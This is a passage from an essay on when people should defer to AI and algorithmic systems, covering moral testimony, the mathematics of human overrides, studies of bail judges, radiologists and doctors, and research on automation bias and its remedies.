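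Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that language models may be "bullshit machines", in the philosophical sense of "bullshit" as talk produced without concern for truth. He adds that they cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility for what they produce. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective's journal, asking in his title why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. Hauswald seems right on this point, because tests can show that a source is reliable even if it has no concern for truth.

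The objection about responsibility is more persuasive. Sparrow and colleagues argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong for belief, because a hiker can learn which way is north from a compass that nobody vouches for. It is more plausible for an action such as stopping someone's rent money, because the claimant needs a person who will defend the accusation or withdraw it.

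Philosophers of medicine have disagreed about whether doctors should defer to an accurate AI system. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) deny that people can be obliged to rely on such a system, or that AI can have genuine expertise. In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) argue that medical AI should remain a tool under the authority of medical practice, because medicine seeks causes whereas machine learning finds correlations. They consider Alex John London's counterexample that doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although nobody fully understands why it works, and reply that medical researchers keep trying to close such gaps, using randomised trials among other methods.

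That is a good reason to continue the research, but a patient with a suspicious scan mainly needs a correct reading. A randomised trial could also show that a diagnostic program improves patients' health, even if none of its readings were explained.

Bell (2026) notes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that AI systems can act much like human experts and advisers in many situations. But whether or not the program deserves to be called an authority, the caseworker has to know how often it is wrong about claims like the one she is reviewing.

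### Matters on which deciding for oneself counts for more

Raz did not think better results always justify authority. His independence condition, which *The Service Conception* lists alongside the normal justification thesis, limits authority to matters on which it is better to conform to one's reasons than to decide for oneself. Choosing a spouse plausibly falls outside that limit. Even if a program arranged happier marriages than people do on their own, many people would want to choose for themselves, and they would not be making a mistake.

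A person can have good reason to make some decisions herself even when a machine would choose more reliably. Plausible examples are whether to have a child, which religion to follow and whether to accept a risky operation. In these cases, making the choice herself is part of what makes the result good for her. High stakes alone do not give her this reason. Someone deciding which wire to cut to defuse a bomb has no good reason to prefer her own choice to the correct one.

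Many medical decisions involve both kinds of question. Kerasidou and Kerasidou draw on the philosopher Dylan Mirek Popowicz, who argues that the right treatment for a patient depends partly on her situation and values, and that the doctor's task is to help her see what counts as a good reason. Accuracy matters most when reading a scan. Once the patient knows what it shows, she has a claim to decide about surgery, even if a program could predict which choice she would regret less.

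An official deciding about someone else cannot invoke the independence condition on her own behalf, because the condition protects people's control over their own lives, and a decision about rent money affects the claimant's life. A caseworker may find her job more satisfying when she makes the decisions, and that has some value, but it hardly justifies leaving even one more honest family without rent. She could invoke the condition on the claimant's behalf, perhaps to let the claimant choose how to repay a debt, but that counts against a decision by a human official as much as against one by a machine.

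A community might still value having its own members make certain decisions. Citizens could prefer trial by jury even if a machine convicted fewer innocent people, although the additional people wrongly convicted would have grounds to complain. Raz's theory offers limited help here, since *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel, 2012) argues that the theory cannot convincingly explain democratic authority. This preference would need a separate defence, based on what makes public decisions legitimate.

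### Taking a moral conclusion on trust

Many people who defer to a doctor about a diagnosis think it odd to defer to anyone about right and wrong. The philosopher Alison Hills explains why in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009). She imagines Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Eleanor asks a reliable friend instead of thinking the questions through, and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong.

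Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor does not understand why, because understanding requires being able to explain the reasons in her own words and to draw the right conclusion about similar cases. Hills thinks moral understanding matters because people who have it can handle new situations, justify themselves to others and act for the reasons that make an action right. She does not object to moral advice that people use to improve their own thinking.

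One reply is that thinking for oneself can make matters worse. Lackey quotes Paulina Sliwa, who points out that someone worried about her own bias has no guarantee that further reflection will be less biased. A man who knows that he often fails to recognise sexism may do better to trust a perceptive colleague's judgement. Deferring also does not have to prevent understanding, since Eleanor can accept her friend's answer and work out the reasons later. When an error would seriously harm someone else, avoiding it may matter more than the agent's understanding.

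These replies depend on knowing whose moral verdicts are reliable. Lackey reports that Sarah McGrath doubts anyone can know this, because there is no uncontroversial way to check who gets moral questions right. Testing a machine raises the same difficulty. The difficulty is less serious when the person deferring has specific evidence of their own weakness, as the man who keeps missing sexist remarks does.

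Questions do not divide neatly into factual ones for deference and moral ones for understanding. Ernest Sosa contrasted questions of value, on which people seek their own understanding, with practical questions, on which they defer for correct information. Kallestrup and Cavasin call this contrast too simplistic in *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics*. Benefit decisions, for example, can mix factual and moral questions. A caseworker who adopts a program's recommendation to stop payment also adopts the moral weighting behind its threshold, perhaps without knowing it. A caseworker who takes only the probability from the program does not adopt that weighting.

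Officials often defer on moral matters. A caseworker who thinks the benefit rules are too harsh must normally apply them anyway. But legislators chose those rules in public, and claimants can read them and challenge how the office applies them. None of this is true of a moral verdict that a caseworker gets from a language model and adopts on trust.

Suppose the caseworker asks a model whether it would be unfair to treat the woman's arrangement with her sister as concealment. The model outputs "yes", and the caseworker continues the payments without knowing why it would be unfair. The woman gets her rent money and has little reason to care whether the caseworker deserves moral credit, so the part of Hills's argument about moral credit has less force for an official than for Eleanor.

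The need to justify a decision to others is a stronger consideration. If the model had produced "no", the woman would have lost her money, and the caseworker could not have told her what she had done wrong. Lackey argues that experts should not flatly assert something in their own field when their only grounds are someone else's word. Her example is an oncologist who gives a patient a diagnosis solely because a colleague told her it was correct. The oncologist may be right, but she cannot answer the questions the patient is entitled to ask, just as the caseworker could not answer the woman's.

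The caseworker also needs to understand the reasons so that she can treat later claimants consistently. If a later claimant has his payments sent to a neighbour's account rather than a sister's, she will have to decide whether that difference matters. She could ask the model again, but without the reasons behind its first answer she could not tell whether the two answers were consistent. If she asks for the arguments on both sides, tests them against the file and can defend her conclusion to the woman without the model's help, she has taken moral advice in Hills's sense and made the judgement herself.

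## When human overrides improve decisions

In the invented example, a caseworker improved on a more accurate fraud program by overriding it only on strong evidence that the program lacked. Studies of real doctors, judges and other reviewers who can depart from a machine's answer have mostly had less encouraging results.

### What an override adds or takes away

The formula for that caseworker's overrides, *a* + *s*(2*q* − 1), holds only when there are two possible answers. A more general version keeps *a*, the machine's overall accuracy, and *s*, the share of cases the reviewer overrides. Within those cases, let *h* (the earlier *q*) be her accuracy and *m* the accuracy the machine would have had. Then

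final accuracy = *a* + *s* × (*h* − *m*).

In a yes-or-no decision, one of the two answers must be right, so *m* = 1 − *h* and, as before, overrides help when more than half of them are right. Suppose the machine is right 90 per cent of the time and she overrides it in 10 per cent of cases. If 60 per cent of her overrides are right, final accuracy is

0.90 + 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.92.

If only 30 per cent of them are right, it is

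0.90 + 0.10 × (0.30 − 0.70) = 0.86.

Over 1,000 cases, the two reviewers compare as follows:

| | 60% of overrides right | 30% of overrides right |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's mistakes corrected | 60 | 30 |
| Machine's correct answers spoiled | 40 | 70 |
| Correct decisions | 920 | 860 |

Being right in 60 per cent of overrides is hard because the machine makes only 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases. If a reviewer chose 100 cases to override at random, she would correct about 10 mistakes, while the better reviewer corrects 60. A reviewer who overrides more than 200 cases cannot raise accuracy, because at most 100 of her overrides can be right. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, that limit falls to 20 cases, so reviewers need to override less often as machines improve.

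When a question has more than two possible answers, the person and the machine can both be wrong. A doctor who is right in only 30 per cent of her overrides still improves accuracy if the machine would have been right in 20 per cent of those cases.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If an office considers wrongly stopping a payment four times as bad as paying a fraudulent claim, it should accept overrides that restore payments as long as more than one in five is correct.

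### Clinicians and formulas

Psychologists call it clinical prediction when a person combines the facts of a case in her head, and statistical prediction when a formula or table does. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were favourable for each man. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole slightly better than this tally did, but were much worse at predicting failure and left many cases undecided.

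Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in every one. The 1996 article reports a larger analysis of 136 studies, which Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. The studies tested predictions about health and behaviour, ranging from diagnoses to bankruptcies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. Clinicians' training and experience made almost no difference to how they compared with the formula.

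In most of these studies, the clinicians had all the information that went into the formula and more. In a 1943 study, for example, college counsellors interviewed each first-year student and read the student's personality and interest tests and an eight-page form before predicting their grades. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades did about as well for women and better for men.

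These results count against replacing a formula with a clinician, but they do not measure overrides directly, because most of the studies compared a person working alone with a formula working alone. A counsellor who predicts worse than the equation across all students might still spot a few whom it gets badly wrong. The results show that extra information is not enough, since the counsellors had plenty and still predicted worse.

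People can also supply observations. A 1941 scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy used 30 ratings, some of which were psychiatrists' own rather vague impressions. The scale correctly identified 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52 per cent. People had made useful observations about the patients but were worse than the scale at combining them.

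Clinicians often said that they used both a formula and their own judgement. Grove and Meehl call this a compromise that avoids the practical question of how to combine the facts about one person into one prediction. If the formula predicts that a prisoner will break parole and the psychiatrist predicts that he won't, the parole board cannot act on both, so it needs a rule for when to follow the psychiatrist.

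### The broken leg

Meehl's 1954 book contains the best-known example of when a person should override a statistical prediction. Suppose an equation gives a 90 per cent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would stop relying on the equation, even if it has an excellent record.

This override is good because the fact is easy to establish and nearly decisive, and the equation did not use it. Broken legs are also rare, so a statistician might have too few examples to include them in the equation. If reviewers overrode a machine only in cases like this, they would make few overrides, and almost all of them would be right.

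Many facts can seem like a broken leg. An interviewer may feel that an applicant's weak handshake changes everything, although it predicts almost nothing. In the benefit case, the bank's letter closing the woman's account is a much better candidate than her nervousness on the telephone, because the caseworker can verify the letter and it explains the fact that led to the flag. Honest people are often nervous when an official asks them about fraud.

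A fact the program lacked also stops being a reason to override once the program takes it into account. If the office starts giving the program every bank letter, a caseworker who still adjusts for a letter will count it twice.

### People and AI together

More recent experiments have tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 of these experiments. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

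Those experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most tested systems older than today's language models, so the findings are partly out of date. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. Both analyses express differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

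| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People therefore did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. An organisation that has to keep a person in charge for legal reasons will care most about the first comparison. One that promises that human review makes a good system better needs to show that the combination beats the better performer alone, which is a demanding test because researchers identify that performer only after seeing the results.

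The 2026 figure for the second comparison comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. A second AI system checked random samples of 30 papers at each stage and agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions at the first screening and 83 per cent after full reading, but the human checks were small. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular office. They included only peer-reviewed experiments, which are usually published some time after the models they test.

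Who was better at the task to begin with made a large difference in the 2024 analysis. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
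| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was 73 per cent accurate on both tasks. People raised this to 90 per cent on the bird pictures, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes the AI made in every 100. On the hotel reviews, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This explanation is plausible, but the pooled results do not test it.

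Doctors have shown a similar pattern with language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians in late 2023. Those who could use a language model did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than those with conventional resources. The model alone outperformed both groups, scoring 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have rejected good answers, but they may also have asked poor questions, like the readers of Chinese court rulings who did not know what to ask a chatbot. We cannot judge from the trial how good their overrides were, and doctors now have much stronger models.

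MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a newer trial that also found no gain in accuracy when doctors used Prof. Valmed, a language model with European certification for medical use, to diagnose rheumatic conditions. These doctors took less time per case than doctors without it. Saving time without losing accuracy is a benefit, but it doesn't support the claim that doctors and AI together make better diagnoses.

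Models have become harder for a reviewer to improve on. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and Kanjee, 2026) compared a model with hundreds of physicians in five experiments, and with doctors giving second opinions on real emergency-room patients. The model did better in every comparison. If the pattern from 2024 still holds, a doctor who freely revises such a model's diagnoses will make them worse on average, unless she knows something about the patient that the model does not.

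### What bail judges did with extra information

Bail judges in the United States often have information that an algorithm lacks. They decide whether a defendant should stay in jail before trial, and many see a computer-generated risk score and recommendation first. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; journal version 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm was a simple points system, so this too is evidence about older technology.

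The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining. An override could reflect a different view of who was dangerous or a greater willingness to take risks. To separate the two, the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how often people would have missed court or been arrested again if she had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

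Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The economists measured how often the defendants these judges released got into trouble, then extrapolated to estimate the rate for everyone with a similar score.

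The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

Good and bad judges had similar experience and political affiliations, and they overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. The good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used private information, meaning facts the judge has but the algorithm does not use. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the bad judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records also showed that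 the bad judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of whether a defendant would get into trouble.

The evidence about the judges' reasons is weaker than the main result because it relies partly on self-reports. It also comes from an unusual court. Judges there generally decided from a written report before the hearing, and most hearings took less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything that was not already in the report. A caseworker who can phone a claimant's relatives may be better placed to discover a decisive fact that the algorithm did not take into account.

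Many organisations would like to let only their best reviewers override the machine. The bail study suggests that this would work in principle, but Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify the good judges because their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise, even after they excluded judges with fewer than 100 cases.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even experts with useful private information can combine it badly with a machine's prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, some with no other information, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both.

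The AI, described in 2019, was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history did improve it, so the radiologists had valuable information that the AI lacked. Their estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they were not ignoring it. The predictions improved their readings when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain.

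Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view. They also treated the two as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has a 20 per cent chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies those odds by four. The odds become 1 to 1, a 50 per cent chance. If the AI then flags the disease because of the same shadow, a radiologist who counts this as new evidence will multiply the odds by four again and arrive at 80 per cent.

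Counting evidence shared with the AI twice does more damage than giving the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that someone whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still benefits from seeing its prediction, though less than she could, while someone who counts shared evidence twice can do worse than if she had never seen it.

They conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This contradicts the common assumption that sensitive cases should always involve both the AI and a radiologist. They calculated this from the experimental results, so a hospital would still need to test such a system on its own patients.

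Another possible remedy is to have the clinician and the AI assess each case separately before the AI writes a synthesis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a system that works this way and tried it with 70 clinicians. This makes it easier to see where the clinician and the AI disagree. But two separate assessments can still rely on the same symptom, so the clinician also needs to know what the AI based its answer on.

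### Learning where the machine fails

A reviewer needs to find the cases in which the machine is much less accurate than usual. The machine's confidence scores can help if, unlike the fraud program's, they match how often it is right. The office could then send only the low-confidence cases to a caseworker. This would not catch mistakes made with high confidence, such as those caused by a missing bank letter, so the caseworker would also need a way to reopen a case when new facts arrived.

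People and AI may work better together when they divide a task than when both do all of it. This pattern appeared in the 2026 analysis, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a lead for further experiments because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. It fits the older findings that clinicians noticed useful things but combined them poorly. For example, a caseworker could find out why two claimants share an account and record the answer in a form the program can use.

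The evidence on explanations is less consistent. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference. In the newer analysis, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation. Language models may give more useful explanations than older systems did, or the experiments with explanations may have been easier in some other way.

Feedback should help reviewers learn which of their overrides are right, but in many jobs they get it for only some decisions. A bail judge may hear about a released defendant who is arrested again, but will never find out whether a detained defendant would have caused trouble. Radiologists have a related problem, since most of the chest conditions in the experiment have no definitive test.

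Dramatic feedback can make decisions worse. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker bail judges detained many more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct rates for a given release rate. Public pressure did not help much either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

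An office could give its caseworkers better feedback by fully investigating a random sample of their overrides. It would not need to investigate the cases in which they agreed with the program, because those do not affect whether the overrides helped. If 60 out of 100 sampled overrides were right, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 50 to 70 per cent, which is just enough to suggest that overriding does more good than harm. If one caseworker were right in 12 out of 20, the interval would run from about 39 to 81 per cent, which is too wide to show whether her overrides helped. The office would learn more by pooling overrides made for the same kind of reason, such as a documented family arrangement.

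Some overrides come from algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. People are especially prone to it after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, this aversion appears in 75 per cent of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among highly expert decision-makers. It matters for accuracy because people who override out of general distrust do not pick out the cases where the algorithm is weak. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of missing errors they should have corrected.

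### Decisions without a known right answer

All these measurements require someone to decide which answer was right. This was easiest for the bail judges, because the law in their city required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. Even there, the records showed new arrests rather than new crimes, and police do not catch every offender. For the X-rays, "accuracy" meant agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

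Sentencing is harder to assess because judges may pursue several aims at once, including punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation. Suppose a program predicts that a young mother is likely to reoffend and recommends prison, but the judge gives her a community sentence so that she can look after her child. If she reoffends, the prediction was right, but the judge may have expected this and still thought prison was too harsh, so the new offence does not show that the override was a mistake. Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing algorithms often address only some of the aims judges may consider, which makes it difficult to measure the effect of human discretion.

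A commander who applies the rule of proportionality has a similar problem. The rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Investigators can later establish how many civilians died and whether the target was a barracks, but not how many deaths would have been excessive. Reasonable commanders may disagree about that even when they accept the same facts. In the override formula, *h* and *m* therefore cannot be given values until someone supplies a standard, and whoever supplies it has already made much of the disputed judgement.

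Researchers can still test parts of such decisions. They can check whether the commander's factual beliefs were right, and whether a judge gives similar sentences in cases she considers alike. They can also look for influences that nobody would defend, such as the local football team's loss that week. A reviewer who fails these tests has a poor claim to override the machine, but passing them would not show that she had correctly weighed a military advantage against the lives of nearby civilians.

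## Whether people keep judging once the machine has answered

A reviewer can correct a machine's mistakes only if she keeps examining cases after seeing its answers. Too little time makes this impossible, but people often stop even when they have enough. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer on whether the figure was above 25 per cent. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The harmful switches made up about 7 per cent of all assessments with or without time pressure, although the pressure made the experts' estimates less accurate.

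### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer, or the absence of a warning, without the checks that would expose an error. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The caseworker commits the first kind if she stops an honest woman's rent money because the program flagged the claim. She commits the second kind if she assumes that unflagged claims have been checked. The invented fraud program leaves 9,330 of 10,000 claims unflagged, and she would pay all 20 of the fraudulent claims among them.

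Omissions attract less attention because hardly anyone reopens a file that the software did not flag. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites evidence that incorrect prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had identified without it. People also overlook rare things when no machine is involved. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. If the same holds for checking a machine, reviewers may miss a larger share of its mistakes as it improves and mistakes become rarer.

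*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments on people working with automated systems. It found that people monitor a system less well when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not correct this. Automation bias affected both experts and novices, whether they worked alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. An office therefore cannot assume that a second reviewer or a warning in the manual will solve the problem.

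### Why reviewers stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey trace both problems partly to attention. In some of the experiments, participants looked at the readings that contradicted the machine but still followed its advice, apparently without taking in what they had seen. A record that the caseworker opened the bank's letter would therefore not prove that she considered it.

Reviewers also learn to trust a machine that is usually right. Suppose checking a claim properly takes 20 minutes and the program is wrong about one claim in 100. A caseworker who checks every claim properly will find about one mistake every 33 hours. Each check that finds nothing gives her a reason to check less carefully next time, which may be reasonable. It becomes dangerous when the program is much less reliable for some claims than for others and she can't tell which.

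*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave for revising a reading after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating itself, some said the output had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, while others said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence level, their main reason was trust in the AI. A reviewer can therefore become more confident in an answer without looking at the image again.

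According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check independently. The caseworker can compare two account numbers in seconds, but finding out why a woman uses her sister's account takes a phone call and perhaps a letter to a bank.

Disagreeing with the machine can also put the reviewer at personal risk. If the caseworker follows a wrong flag, she shares the blame with the supplier and the manager who bought the program. But if she overrides a flag and the claim turns out to be fraudulent, she takes the blame alone, especially if the office demands written reasons only for overrides. Most experiments cannot measure this pressure, because volunteers assessing invented patients are not disciplined for disagreeing. They may therefore understate how often people go along with a machine at work.

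### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving people advice that they know is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists, each of whom read 50 mammograms with suggestions for a standard rating of how suspicious the image looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

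| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. But the comparison is between good and bad advice, so part of the gap comes from the help that good advice gave. Measuring the harm done by bad advice also requires knowing how people perform without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included this baseline. Their accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

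Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 scans unremarkable without the AI's false alarms, but only 7 because of them. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable in both conditions. This is weak evidence that experts are immune, because there were only about three readers at each level of experience, and especially given the mammography results.

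People may follow bad advice whoever gives it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues wrote all the advice themselves but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy with or without the AI label, so replacing the machine with a human adviser would not necessarily solve the problem.

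Trials with language models have found similar effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could choose to consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could choose to consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of the doctors in each group consulted them.

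The doctors with flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment. That figure averages all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three with errors, it averaged about 28 points in those three. The trial had no group without AI and no untrained doctors, so it shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable but not whether training made them less vulnerable.

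*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers counter-evidence from ordinary practice. It describes a trial in which some specialists had help from a chatbot when seeing patients. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these specialists' clinical notes from those of specialists without the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. It does not show that they would have noticed a wrong one, since copying is hard to detect when a doctor and the chatbot already agree.

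### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The JudgmentLens experiment left open whether source links help readers notice a wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined this with doctors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built an assistant called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and gave a final answer.

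Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones, so CORA helped them much more often than it hurt. But how they handled disagreement depended heavily on whether they thought the citations supported the machine:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, CORA right: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
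| Doctor right at first, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking citations was useful on the whole, because CORA was right more often when its sources supported it. But in 23 cases a doctor had the right answer and thought that a source supported the wrong one, and in 15 of those the doctor gave up the right answer. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the difference. A doctor who was already inclined to agree with CORA may have read its sources more generously.

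### What the remedies cost

Explanations are the most popular remedy for overreliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations sometimes increased overreliance, but reduced it when checking the output was easier than doing the task alone. A caseworker can easily check an explanation such as "payments go to account 4471, which another claimant uses", but "the pattern resembles known fraud" may reassure her without giving her anything to check.

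In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanation formats on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. The other two formats produced no statistically reliable gain.

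Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures give limited support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model in 80 per cent of cases with the list, but they followed it about as often with the reasoning (30 per cent) as with the bare answer (31 per cent). GPT-4 was also right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, against 75 per cent when it did not, so some of the gain may have come from better diagnoses. The reasoning format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this, but not in one restricted to cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

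Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which make people think instead of quickly accepting an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such methods on 199 online participants who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants either decided first, waited for the AI's suggestion, or had to ask for it. They overrelied on the AI less than people who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, but they least liked the methods that reduced overreliance most. The methods also mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking.

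Deciding first leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before the machine influenced her, but it does not guarantee that she will hold on to a right answer, as the pathologists and Chanda's doctors showed. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The main drawback of deciding first is the time it takes, because the reviewer does the whole job before she gets any help. A hospital that bought the AI to read scans faster has a strong incentive to drop the requirement.

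Displaying uncertainty can direct a reviewer's effort to the cases that need it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks, together with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

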